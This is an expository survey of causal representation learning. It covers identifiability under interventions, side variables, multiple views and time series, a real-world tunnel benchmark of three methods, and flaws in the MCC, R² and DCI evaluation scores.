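Much of this depends on the interventions being perfect. The variable H := cT + U_G fitted the undisturbed readings for any c and equals the glow when c = 2. Suppose that the operator polishes the bar further instead of fitting the sleeve, so that the effect of temperature on glow falls from 2 to 1. The coefficient of T in H then falls from c to c − 1. This is a soft intervention on H whatever c is, so the experiment does not help single out the glow. Fitting the sleeve lowers the coefficient from c to c − 2, which removes the effect of temperature on H completely only if c = 2.

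We therefore have to tell the learner that the cut was complete. If it wrongly treats the extra polishing as a perfect intervention, it will estimate c = 1 and return G − T instead of the glow. For the bar with T = 2 and G = 4.5, it would return 2.5. The model would fit the readings from all the environments exactly, and more readings from the same environments would not reveal the mistake.

Soft interventions can also leave some arrows in the causal graph undetermined. When the equations are linear, Buchholz and colleagues recover which variables are upstream of which, but not whether an upstream variable acts directly or only through others. Even less can be recovered if every intervention on a variable with causes only rescales its noise or shifts its mean. The learner can then treat the noise terms themselves as the variables, and Buchholz and colleagues show that any causal graph fits.

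Soft interventions reveal more when the causal equations are nonlinear. If the mixing is linear, the score-based approach can then recover the whole graph, though some variables stay blended with some of their causes. To see which ones, suppose the bar's glow G also charges a solar cell, with charge C := G + U_C. A learner that replaced G with G + T would need a new arrow from temperature to charge to cancel the added T, so it can't do this and keep the correct graph. But it could replace C with C + G and keep the same arrows, because nothing depends on the charge. If the bar's heat also affected the cell directly, the arrow from temperature to charge would already exist, and the glow could be blended with temperature again.

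Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, study linear systems in which an environment may involve soft interventions on several variables at once, and the affected variables are unknown. Given enough varied environments, the whole causal graph is identifiable, but in general a variable may stay mixed with any cause that is also a direct cause of all its effects. They call this the *surrounded-node ambiguity*, and it is essentially unavoidable.

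Intervening on several variables at once hinders recovery less if the interventions are perfect. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) and *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) both fully recover the variables when the mixing is linear, under conditions on how the interventions vary. With soft interventions on several variables, the second paper recovers each variable only up to a blend with all the variables upstream of it.

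Ng and colleagues extend the result for general environments to nonlinear mixing. Their causal equations have normal noise and must not all be linear, because the proof gets the direction of the arrows from third derivatives of the log density, which vanish in linear systems. They recover the full graph, and the variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity. A revised version of the paper withdrew an earlier claim to be stronger than Jin and Syrgkanis on the last point. The number of environments they need is at least

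3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1

where n is the number of variables and s the number of variables without effects. To find e and t, one links every pair of variables that are cause and effect or share an effect, and counts the links and triangles. For a bar with curved equations this gives 8 environments, and for the chain from temperature to glow to charge it gives 14. Von Kügelgen and colleagues need 6 for the same chain. The environments must also differ in sufficiently independent ways, so 14 slightly different heater settings would not do. Ng and colleagues tested the method only on simulated systems of three variables.

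Too few environments leave some variables undetermined. If the operator had only made the heater unsteady, the learner would have found the temperature, but every value of c would still fit, including c = 0, which means no arrow. Squires and colleagues prove that one intervention per hidden variable is necessary in the worst case. When the variables are known and only the arrows are missing, one fewer is enough. Some single experiments are more informative than others. The sleeve and lamp alone would reveal that there is an arrow, since the change has rank two, but preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the variables and coefficients would remain undetermined.

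### Can anyone intervene on a variable that nobody has found?

Jin and Syrgkanis call interventions on single hidden variables unrealistic, because the experimenter does not yet know what the variables are. Requiring an intervention that changes only the glow seems circular when the goal is to discover that glow exists.

The theorems apply even when the experimenter doesn't know which hidden variable each intervention changes, provided that each changes just one. Squires and colleagues show how to sort the resulting datasets. Two perfect interventions have the same target if the inverse covariances of their data differ by a matrix of rank one, and the dataset without an intervention is the one whose differences from the others have the lowest total rank. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated 50 two-variable systems and fitted a model for each possible graph and assignment of targets. In most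 cases the correct model fitted new data best. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) shows that the graph can be learned without learning the distributions of the hidden variables.

Results for "unknown" intervention targets can still require some knowledge of those targets. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' main theorem requires knowing which single-variable interventions share a target. Ng and colleagues point out that this amounts to knowing the targets, apart from their names. Assuming this knowledge is reasonable when two datasets come from turning the same knob to different settings, but not when they come from two hospitals.

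The more serious difficulty is that someone must have changed each variable on its own, whether or not they knew it. Painting the bar black fails this requirement because it changes both the bar's glow and its temperature. Linear systems allow a partial test, since a change of rank three or more shows that an action changed more than one variable directly. The test can't detect the problem with the bar, because two sensors never give a rank above two. Even in larger systems, it misses some actions on two variables.

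Natural shifts may also provide environments. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention differences in climate or time, which may change some mechanisms but not others, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts. Such shifts need no experimenter, but a change of season seldom cuts a variable off from its causes or affects only one variable. The results for general environments suit such data better, though they require many more environments and leave some variables blended.

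Gene perturbations are the most promising case, since biologists can change many genes separately and measure thousands of cells after each change. Squires and colleagues used data on 90,000 lung cancer cells with 83 different mutations of KRAS, a gene involved in many cancers. They treated each mutation as an intervention on a different hidden variable. Several mutations already known to drive cancer acted on variables with many downstream effects. Five of the 83 hidden variables were associated with survival in a separate group of 589 patients, at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1.

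The researchers describe these results as exploratory, and their simulations are a reason for caution. To show that the method could recover a model fitted to ten of the mutations, they generated artificial datasets of between one million and 100 million samples from that model. Many genetic tools also make soft interventions. RNA interference, for example, reduces a gene's activity without necessarily cutting the gene off from whatever regulates it.

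Interventions can cover too few variables even when biologists know what the variables are. Wu and colleagues used a study of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine conditions. Seven of the conditions had known protein targets, but they acted on only six of the proteins, and two of those conditions acted on the same protein in different ways. If the proteins were observed only through unknown sensors, five would have no intervention of their own, and the theorems that require one for every variable would not apply.

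## Can several views, time or side information replace interventions?

Interventions often target only some of the variables, as with the immune-cell proteins, and many datasets contain no interventions. Other information can help a learner separate hidden variables: a label that goes with changes in their distribution, several views of the same moment, the order of events in time, or the knowledge that there are few connections or that the variables take only a few values. This information is often enough to find the variables, but it reveals fewer of the causal arrows between them.

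### A label for each day

Suppose nobody intervenes on the polished bar, but we write down the day of each pair of readings. On some days the heater is less steady, and on others the bars vary more in how much soot they carry. The day is then a side variable. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that such a variable u can make hidden variables identifiable even when the mixing is curved. It may be a time, a class label or almost anything else recorded alongside the data. Their model is

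x = f(z) + ε
p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp( Σⱼ tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) ) / Nᵢ(u)

Here f is the mixing function and ε is measurement noise. The product means the hidden variables are independent once we know u. The functions tᵢⱼ give k features of each variable that u can shift, and λᵢⱼ(u) sets the size of each shift. Qᵢ is a fixed part of the distribution, and Nᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. For normal variables with mean 0 whose variances change with u, k is 1 and the feature is z². If the means change too, k is 2.

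The bar's readings come from two independent sources, the temperature T and the surface noise U_G. Say that both have variance 1 on Monday, that the variances are 4 and 2 on Tuesday, and that they are 2 and 4 on Wednesday. As with interventions, the mixing function cancels when we compare the density of the same readings on two days. The logarithms of the ratios are

Tuesday to Monday: 0.375T² + 0.25U_G² − 1.04
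Wednesday to Monday: 0.25T² + 0.375U_G² − 1.04

These are two different blends of the same two squares. The learner's coordinates must fit the same pattern, so the square of each must also be a blend of T² and U_G². A blend that contains both squares is zero only when T and U_G are both zero, but a coordinate of a plane is zero along a whole line. Each learned coordinate can therefore contain only one of the sources, and the learner recovers both, up to order and scale.

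In general the side variable must take at least nk + 1 values, where n is the number of hidden variables and k is the number of statistics, such as the mean or variance, that shift for each one. This bar needs three days, while ten variables whose means and variances both shift need 21. The days must also differ in more than the size of their shifts. If every λ had moved half as far on Wednesday as on Tuesday, the second comparison would only have repeated the first. Enough varied days determine the features up to a linear blend. Further conditions remove the blend, except when the variables are normal and only their means shift, because the learner can then rotate the variables and their means together.

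Khemakhem and colleagues turned this into a method, the identifiable variational auto-encoder, by making the prior distribution over its coordinates depend on u. In a simulation with five sources and 40 time segments, it reached an MCC above 0.95, while three auto-encoders without the segment label failed to recover the sources. An earlier method trained a classifier to distinguish the segments. It failed when a single observed quantity identified the segment, because the classifier could then succeed without separating the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

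Independence given u is the most troublesome assumption here. Temperature and glow violate it, because hot bars glow more brightly than cold ones on every day of the week. The method would return the temperature and the surface noise as its coordinates, not the glow.

### Two views of the same moment

A second view can help because some things stay the same between views. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study the common practice of training a network on pairs of images, in which one is an edited copy of the other. The edit might crop the picture or change its colours. They split the hidden variables into content c, which the edit leaves alone, and style s, which it may change:

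x = f(c, s), x̃ = f(c, s̃)

An encoder g then minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term makes the two outputs agree. On its own, it would allow an encoder that always returns the same number, so the second term rewards entropy H, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and the researchers must know how many content variables there are. If these and some smoothness conditions hold, the encoder recovers the content as a block, meaning that the content variables may stay blended with one another but not with the style. This helps explain why such training produces good image classifiers, since cropping or recolouring a picture of a horse doesn't change what animal it shows.

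Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow any number of views, each of which may miss some of the variables. They compare this to medicine, where an X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection. View k is xₖ = fₖ(z_Sₖ), where Sₖ lists the variables that affect it. Each view has its own encoder.

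In the bar example, the first view comes from the two existing sensors, which read T + G and G. A second pair elsewhere in the room reads T + R and R, where R is the brightness of the room. With T = 2, G = 4.5 and R = 1, the first view is (6.5, 4.5) and the second is (3, 1). The two encoders must agree exactly for every bar. The first encoder's output therefore can't depend on the glow, because the second view doesn't contain it, and a correlation between the glow and the room's brightness wouldn't allow an exact match. Both encoders can use only the temperature, which each can find by subtracting its second reading from its first. The entropy term spreads the output evenly between 0 and 1, so a temperature of 2 becomes its percentile, 0.98, or 0.02 if the scale is reversed.

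The two views are not enough to identify the glow. The first view is a function of T and G, but it can equally be written as a function of T and G + 7T, and the second view gives no reason to prefer either form. Requiring the remaining coordinate to be independent of temperature would again pick out the surface noise instead of the glow.

Adding views can separate the variables into smaller blocks. In an example with four views and six variables, the first two views share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, while the first and third share 1, 2, 3 and 4. One encoder per view can recover all such shared blocks at once. Comparing views cannot separate variables 1 and 2 from each other, because both appear in all four views.

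All of this requires the shared variables to be exactly the same in every view. If each sensor added its own noise, no two encoders could agree perfectly and still keep any information about the bar. With edited images, it is hard to find an edit that changes only the style, as von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues found for specific properties of rendered objects. A recovered content block may also predict the style well. In their simulations, it explained 7% of the variation in style when everything was independent and 80% when content affected style.

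### Films with known interventions

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, use sequences of images in which somebody may intervene at any step. Each causal variable depends on variables at the previous step, and the image depends on all the current ones:

Cᵢᵗ = fᵢ(parents of Cᵢ at step t − 1, εᵢ)
Xᵗ = h(C₁ᵗ, …, C_Kᵗ, Eᵗ)

Eᵗ is noise in the image. The learner also receives a list Iᵗ of zeros and ones that shows which variables somebody intervened on, though not the values they were set to. The interventions may be soft.

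CITRIS is an auto-encoder that assigns each of its coordinates to one causal variable or to none. When it predicts the next step, the coordinates assigned to variable i can depend on the whole previous state, but on only one entry in the list, the one for variable i. Suppose the film shows the bar and a separate lamp. A coordinate that blended the bar's temperature with the lamp's brightness would respond to interventions on either, so it would fit the data badly whichever of the two variables it was assigned to.

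This only works if the interventions distinguish the variables. If two variables always change together in the list of interventions, or never appear in it, then in some systems they cannot be separated. Lippe and colleagues give the example of a ball moving in two dimensions. If its positions are normally distributed and there are no separate interventions on the two coordinates, any two perpendicular axes describe its motion equally well.

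Even separate interventions may reveal only part of a variable. In another of their examples, a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes, and an intervention transfers it to the same place in the other box. The learner can determine which box the ball is in, but it can't determine whether the position inside the box belongs to the same causal variable, because the intervention never affects that position. The researchers call the part of a variable that an intervention affects the *minimal causal variable*, and they prove that CITRIS can identify it. This part may matter most to someone who wants to act on the system.

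CITRIS assumes that variables do not affect one another within a time step. A bar glows as soon as it is hot, so a film with one frame per second would violate this assumption. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the successor iCITRIS allows such effects but requires perfect interventions. BISCUIT, a 2023 method from the same group, does not need the list of targets, only a record of what an agent did, such as the movements of a robot arm. It assumes that each variable behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether the agent affected it. CITRIS did well on rendered videos but failed on the apparatus in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

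Ren and colleagues extend recovery over time to hidden events that occur in continuous time rather than in steps, such as the firing of neurons, where each event briefly raises the rate of others. Readings taken at fixed intervals determine the process only at that resolution, so the learned process is guaranteed to approach the true one as the intervals shrink.

### Few connections, or few values

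Sparsity can resolve some cases where a side variable is not enough. Suppose the bar's temperature T and the lamp's brightness L are each normally distributed with variance 1, a heater control raises the mean of T, and a dimmer raises the mean of L. Because the controls shift only the means, the learner could replace T and L with T + L and T − L. But each control would then affect both coordinates, which requires four arrows instead of two. A learner that minimizes the number of arrows will choose T and L.

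Li and colleagues write this preference as a penalty on ‖Ê‖₁, the total size of the estimated arrow weights. They cite 2022 work by Lachapelle and colleagues that called the preference mechanism sparsity. The learner fits how actions and past states affect each variable while keeping the number of effects small. Sparse shift autoencoders, which researchers apply to language models, use a related idea.

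The preference for fewer arrows can also mislead. Suppose one switch controlled both devices, raising T by 1 and L by 3. It would have no effect on 3T − L, so the pair T + 3L and 3T − L would fit the data with one arrow from the switch, whereas the true variables need two. Mechanism sparsity therefore needs actions that affect different sets of variables, much as CITRIS does.

Discrete variables rule out rotations altogether. If a bar is either hot or cold and either sooty or clean, we can write each property as 0 or 1, and a rotated pair of such values is generally no longer a pair of zeros and ones. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* uses this to recover hidden variables from a single undisturbed dataset, without a side variable. In the simplest version, the distribution of observation j depends on

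ηⱼ(z) = βⱼ₀ + Σₖ βⱼₖzₖ

where the sum covers only the few hidden variables linked to that observation. A fuller version adds terms for combinations of variables, and the observations may be continuous, counts or yes-or-no answers.

Knowing that the variables are discrete is not enough to identify them, because the learner could replace "sooty" with "hot or sooty but not both", which is also either true or false. But any sensor that responds only to soot would then need links to both "hot" and the new variable, so a preference for fewer links favours the original. By the theorem, the data determine the variables up to their order, except at exceptional parameter values. The values also keep their meaning, since discrete variables have no scale to stretch.

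One of the paper's applications is educational testing, where each hidden variable is a skill that a student has or hasn't mastered and each question needs only a few skills. Allowing only two values seems reasonable for many skills, but it is a poor simplification for the bar's temperature, because we would have to choose the cutoff between "hot" and "cold" ourselves.

### Does invariance explain all of this?

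Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that many of these methods do the same thing: they look for coordinates that preserve something known to stay the same across datasets. Let A be a set of hidden variables and ι some property of them, such as their values or their distribution. The theory requires that

1. ι is the same for the variables in A across the datasets, and
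2. ι stops being the same as soon as a coordinate depends on any variable outside A.

The learner then looks for coordinates that preserve ι and keep all the information about A. These coordinates can't contain anything from outside A, by the second condition, so they must be an invertible function of the variables in A. The block is therefore identifiable as a whole, though the coordinates may mix its individual variables.

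| Data | What stays the same | For which variables |
|---|---|---|
| Several views of one moment | Their values | Those that all the views share |
| Data with and without an intervention | Their distribution | Those that are neither the target nor downstream of it |
| Successive steps with actions | Their distribution given the previous step | Those that the action does not affect |
| Labels for several tasks | The values on which the labels depend | Those that the tasks share |

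The researchers derive 30 earlier results as special cases. They also prove that variables with no invariance of their own, such as the glow in the two-view example, are not identifiable in general unless they are independent of the invariant ones.

The invariance need not come from a causal intervention, and Yao, Rancati and colleagues tested a case where it could not. They simulated a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ and changed z₂, but let z₃ keep responding to the old value of z₂, which they call a "nintervention". The distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same, so the theory predicted that a learner could recover these two as a block. An auto-encoder with an invariance penalty of the kind used on intervention data did recover them. Its block explained 86% of the variation in z₁, 87% in z₃ and only 7% in z₂. A method can therefore recover the right variables from data that no causal intervention could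 have produced, so its success is not evidence that the changes in the data were interventions.

The guarantee depends heavily on the second condition, which can fail. The researchers conclude from their theorem that one soft intervention on each variable, in a known causal order, is enough to recover every variable up to an element-wise function. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the example of the bar, where the variable H := cT + U_G behaved just like the glow under a soft intervention, whatever the value of c. Mixing some temperature into the glow coordinate preserves the invariance, so the second condition does not hold and the guarantee does not cover this case.

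Yao, Rancati and colleagues say that their framework does not directly include mechanism sparsity or proofs like that of Khemakhem and colleagues, which rely on distributions differing in enough ways rather than on something staying the same. They leave discrete variables to future work.

### Which arrows remain unknown?

A side variable does not reveal causal arrows among the hidden variables, because the method assumes that the hidden variables are independent given the side variable. But a side variable can help find arrows among variables we observe directly. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ should be independent of x₂'s noise term, while x₂ depends on both noise terms. Khemakhem and colleagues recovered the noise terms from brain scans of the hippocampus and tested for this pattern. Two of the arrows they found could not be direct connections anatomically, but both matched indirect effects.

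Views of the same moment don't reveal causal arrows either. In the work on content and style, the arrow can only run from content to style because of an assumption about the edits, not because the learner discovers it.

Time is more informative, because causes precede their effects. Once CITRIS has found the variables, it can estimate which variables at one time step affect which variables at the next. With soft interventions, a minimal causal variable keeps only the parents whose influence the intervention changes, so some of the full variable's arrows may be missing. Mechanism sparsity estimates the variables together with the arrows, both those from actions to variables and those from variables at one step to variables at the next.

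For discrete variables, the method in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* fits a model, draws artificial samples of the hidden variables from it, and then searches for a graph that explains those samples. With enough data it finds the right graph up to Markov equivalence, so if the only hidden variables were "hot" and "bright", it could not determine the direction of the arrow between them.

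A learner that has recovered each variable up to an element-wise function can sometimes get the remaining arrows from an assumption about the form of the causal equations. Yao, Rancati and colleagues use the form

zᵢ := γᵢ(mᵢ(parents of zᵢ) + uᵢ)

where uᵢ is noise and γᵢ is any smooth reversible function. Stretching the scale of zᵢ only changes γᵢ, so the unknown scale does no harm. But the direction still can't be found when the equations are linear and the noise is normal, as they are for the polished bar. To orient that arrow, somebody has to heat the bar or cover it.

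## Do the methods work on real measurements, and how can one tell?

Someone who heats or covers the bar still can't check what a learner has recovered, because the temperature and glow stay hidden. One solution is to build an apparatus in which the experimenter sets the hidden variables, give the learner only the measurements, and compare its output with the settings. Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge did this in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They tested one method that uses interventions, one that uses several views and one that uses video. None of the three recovered the settings in the way its theory guarantees.

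Until then, researchers had mostly tested new methods on artificial data they generated to fit their own assumptions. Such tests can confirm a theorem, but they provide little evidence about whether the assumptions hold for images from a real camera.

### A tunnel with five settings

The apparatus is a tunnel with a lamp at one end. The lamp's light passes through two polarisers, filters that pass only light vibrating in one direction, and then reaches a camera. The five causal variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarisers, θ₁ and θ₂. Other sensors measure the two angles, the current the lamp draws, and the light at three places. A computer controls the five settings, so Gamella and colleagues know the true values for every photograph and can program causal links between the settings.

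The problem should be easy because the physics is simple. Until the camera overexposes, the pixels brighten almost in proportion to the LEDs. The polarisers let through a fraction of the light proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

which is 88% of the maximum when they are 20° apart and zero when they are at right angles. Near right angles they also tint the light slightly. A small neural network can imitate the photographs closely, and they are much simpler than the computer-drawn scenes on which some of these methods had succeeded.

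The angles are harder to recover than the colours, though. The formula depends only on the difference between them, so angles of 30° and 10° dim the light exactly as much as 50° and 30° do. Different settings still produce different photographs, but the differences between these two must be subtler, such as in the reflections from the polarisers' frames.

For comparison, Gamella and colleagues built a simulator that produces images and sensor readings from the same five settings without any noise.

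### Three methods in the tunnel

The first method was Buchholz and colleagues' contrastive method, which learns by telling environments apart and had scored 0.94 on computer-drawn images of balls. Gamella and colleagues linked the five settings by linear equations with normally distributed noise, as the method's theorem requires. They took 10,000 photographs of the undisturbed system and 10,000 under each of five interventions, each shifting the mean of one setting. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) averaged 0.285 over five runs on these 60,000 images, compared with 0.891 on simulated images.

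The estimated graphs had 7.6 errors on average with real images and 2.0 with simulated ones. The researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has, so each missing arrow comes with a false one. This means the method missed an average of one true arrow per run on simulated images and nearly four on real ones. The five runs on real images also produced very different graphs. Tuning didn't help much, as the best of 54 combinations of training settings averaged 0.36.

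The multiview method received four views. The first, the photographs, depends on all five settings. The second consists of the lamp's current and the light readings taken before the second polariser, and depends only on the three colours. The other two are the angle sensors, one for each polariser. According to the theorem, comparing the photographs with the second view should recover the colours as a block, and comparing the photographs with an angle sensor should recover that polariser's angle.

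Gamella and colleagues scored this method by R², the share of a variable's variation that a predictor can explain from the learned coordinates. Across the training settings they tried, the best R² values were between 0.71 and 0.89 for the colours, but mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 for the angles. The method did not properly separate either angle from the other variables. Results on simulated data were similar.

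The failure on the angles is odd, because each angle sensor's reading is almost a straight-line function of its angle. The reported score is the average of the image encoder's score and the sensor encoder's score. If the sensor encoder had just copied the readings, the average would have been about 0.5 even if the image encoder scored zero. A lower average means that the sensor encoder lost information during training that the readings supplied almost directly.

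For CITRIS, which learns from films with known interventions, the researchers recorded 100,000 steps in which the settings drifted and affected one another from one step to the next. At 70% of the steps they set one of the five settings at random and told CITRIS which one. They then tested it on 1,000 images with independent settings. On average, the coordinates that CITRIS assigned to a setting explained only 9% of that setting's variation with real images (R² of 0.092) and 12% with simulated ones (R² of 0.120). Coordinates assigned elsewhere could explain up to 62% of a setting's variation with real images and 64% with simulated ones, so some of the information was there, but under the wrong label. Neither training for twice as long nor fixing the assignment in advance made a difference.

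### Wrong assumptions or failed training?

A method could fail here because the photographs lack the necessary information, because its assumptions are false, or because training didn't find a solution that exists. To test for missing information, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network with the true settings as labels. After training on 5,000 images, it predicted the settings of 500 new ones with an R² of 0.976, or 0.914 for images from the film. They also trained the multiview method's own image encoder with labels, and it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993. So the photographs contain the information needed to recover the angles, and the encoder can extract it.

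The simulator helps separate the other two explanations. The contrastive method did well on simulated images and badly on real ones, so Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is highly sensitive to noise. The method's code assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. In the tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own noise, and the polarisers change the strength of the flicker relative to the camera noise. The theory could be extended to noise that is added to the image, but the tunnel's noise is more complicated.

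Noise is the most likely explanation for the drop, but the simulator also smooths out fine details such as the reflections from the frames. One could test how much of the drop comes from noise by adding realistic noise to the simulated images, or by averaging many photographs taken at the same settings.

Removing the noise did not make CITRIS work and hardly improved the multiview method's results, so noise can't be the main problem for these two methods. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the implementations are fragile. They found that preprocessing, network architecture and training procedure could change the results drastically. For instance, the contrastive method failed in early trials whenever the noise terms in the causal equations did not average zero. They don't know exactly why CITRIS failed, and suggest trying it on a simpler version of the task with only the three colours.

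A bug in their own code seems less likely, because they ran each method on artificial data like that in its original paper, and Buchholz and Yao helped them run their respective methods.

These results don't refute the theorems. The contrastive and multiview theorems assume a mixing function without noise, and the tunnel's camera adds noise. All real cameras do, however, so a method that needs noiseless images has few uses outside simulations. The test also covers only one method of each kind, and Gamella and colleagues favoured methods with public code. Because they programmed the links between the settings themselves, the tunnel tests assumptions about the mixing function, not whether variables in nature follow a structural causal model.

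Later work on the tunnel suggests that finding the variables is the difficult step. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) describes a search for arrows among ten given quantities, the three brightness settings and seven sensor readings. The search used 40,000 measurements, including interventions on each colour, but no information about which colour each intervention affected. The sparsest solution contained all 21 physical links from the lamp to the sensors, both links that the experimenters had programmed, and only four false links.

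Some methods do worse, even when given the variables. In *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for finding arrows, an older method called GIES found 72% of the tunnel's true links, but only 42% of the links it reported were real. Other papers use the tunnel for prediction. *CIDER-FM* (2026) covers predicting a light sensor's reading when somebody sets the red LEDs, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) includes predictions from image features that stay fixed. A model can do either task without recovering the hidden settings.

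### What served as the truth elsewhere?

The best scores come from simulations, because researchers know every variable in them. *CausalVerse* (2025) is a benchmark of realistic simulated images and videos, which Li and colleagues chose because it gives full access to the true variables. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) reports on estimating a system's state from two cameras. The MCC was above 0.9 when training gave enough weight to a score-based loss, which rewards sparse changes, but below 0.15 with reconstruction alone. This is good evidence for the theory's claim that reconstruction is not enough.

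In biology, researchers have many interventions but don't know the true hidden variables. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) presents a method for predicting how cells respond to gene perturbations. To check whether the method recovers the true variables, its developers tested it on Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-drawn scenes, where it scored between 0.96 and 1.00. A high score means that a flexible predictor can work out the true variables from the learned ones, which is possible even if each learned coordinate mixes several variables. Good predictions about cells wouldn't rule out such mixing either, because a mixed representation can predict just as well.

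Squires and colleagues could check their lung cancer variables more independently, against known cancer mutations and patients' survival. But a variable associated with survival can still be a blend of several causes.

Climate science has the same difficulty. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 application to climate measurements as a sign of the field's potential. Gamella and colleagues list the same work among demonstrations on real data that nobody can analyse in depth because the true variables are unknown.

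An experiment on ants comes closest to a real scientific use with a trustworthy answer. Biologists exposed randomly chosen groups of three ants to a treatment, then filmed treated and untreated groups to see whether the treatment changed how much the ants groomed one another. People labelled grooming in some of the video frames, and a network had to learn a representation that could be used to detect grooming in the rest and estimate the treatment's effect. Because the treatment was randomly assigned, the biologists could check this estimate against the effect measured in the trial. However, the network had labels for grooming, the one variable that mattered, so the experiment tests only whether a learned representation can stand in for a known variable and leaves open whether a method can discover an unknown one.

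### What the usual scores measure

Even when the true variables are known, a high score may not mean that a learner has recovered them. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI, a score based on which coordinates are useful for predicting which variables. They then built representations of known quality by hand and found conditions under which every score misleads.

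The MCC pairs each true variable Zᵢ with a different learned coordinate, using whichever pairing π gives the highest total correlation:

MCC = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ |corr(Zᵢ, Ẑ_π(i))|

Here n is the number of variables. The usual version uses ordinary correlation, and another uses rank correlation, which is unaffected by uneven stretching of a variable's scale.

In the polished bar example, a learner can get a high MCC without separating temperature from glow. Suppose it returns the two sensor readings, T + G and G, unchanged. The second is exactly the glow, so its correlation with the glow is 1. The first is a blend, but hotter bars also glow more, so its correlation with temperature is still 3/√10, or about 0.95. The MCC is therefore 0.97. If temperature and glow kept their variances but were independent, the same readings would score only 0.70.

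Joshi and colleagues derive this dependence in general. Take two variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let each learned coordinate be one variable plus ε times the other, with ε between 0 and 1. Each coordinate's correlation with its own variable is then

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 when the variables are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, though the mixing is the same. In experiments, the MCC of mixed representations rose as high as 0.97. Yao and colleagues state that MCC reaches 1 for mixtures of this kind, but by the formula it only approaches 1 as the variables become perfectly correlated.

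This matters for the tunnel because the contrastive method's theorem allows causal links between the settings, and those links make the settings correlated. Some of the method's 0.891 score on simulated images may reflect these correlations rather than successful separation. The correlations less easily explain the low score on real images.

R² measures different things depending on which learned coordinates the predictor may use. If it may use all of them, R² shows whether they contain the information about a variable, but not whether they separate it from other variables. The raw sensor readings, for example, get a perfect R² for both temperature and glow, since subtracting one reading from the other gives the temperature. That is the right result if the theorem guarantees recovery only up to an affine function.

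A high R² doesn't show that a coordinate contains the variable it predicts, even when the predictor may use only that coordinate. A coordinate that held only the polished bar's temperature would predict the glow with an R² of 0.8, because temperature causes most of the variation in glow. This is why Yao and colleagues, who want to know whether information is in the right coordinate, warn against using R² for correlated variables. Joshi and colleagues can recommend it because they want to know whether the representation still contains the information.

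The DCI disentanglement score starts by training a predictor for each true variable and recording how much it relies on each coordinate. Let pⱼ be the share of a coordinate's total importance that goes to predicting variable j. With d variables, the coordinate scores

D = 1 + (Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log d

Each coordinate's score is 1 if it helps to predict only one variable and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. A coordinate whose importance is split 75–25 between two variables scores 0.19. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to coordinates with more total importance.

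For the bar's raw readings, the predictors are T = X₁ − X₂ and G = X₂. If we measure importance by the size of the coefficients, sensor 1 helps predict only temperature and scores 1, while sensor 2 helps predict both temperature and glow and scores 0. The overall score of 0.33 correctly indicates a problem, but the wrong sensor gets the low score, because sensor 2 measures only glow and sensor 1 is the blend. DCI measures whether a coordinate is needed to work out a variable, not whether it contains that variable.

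DCI can also miss lost variables. Suppose there are ten independent variables and the representation has only one coordinate, which exactly copies one of them. That coordinate is useless for predicting the other nine, so they receive no importance and drop out of the average. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score then approaches 1 with unlimited data, as if nothing were missing. But in one of their experiments with independent variables, DCI fell steadily as they removed variables, possibly because some prediction software rescales importances to add up to 1 even for a variable it can't predict. In the same experiment, MCC stayed at 1 because it scored only matched pairs, while R² fell in proportion to the number of variables lost.

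### When random numbers score well

A large representation tested on few samples can score well by chance. If a column of random numbers has no relation to a true variable, their correlation over N samples will typically be about 1/√N in size. But MCC picks the best match, and with m random columns to choose from, the best is roughly

√(2 ln m / N)

For ten columns and 20 samples, the formula gives 0.48, but Joshi and colleagues report an average MCC of 0.83 for random representations with half as many coordinates as samples. They attribute the difference to approximations that are poor for small samples. The difference is large, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact score.

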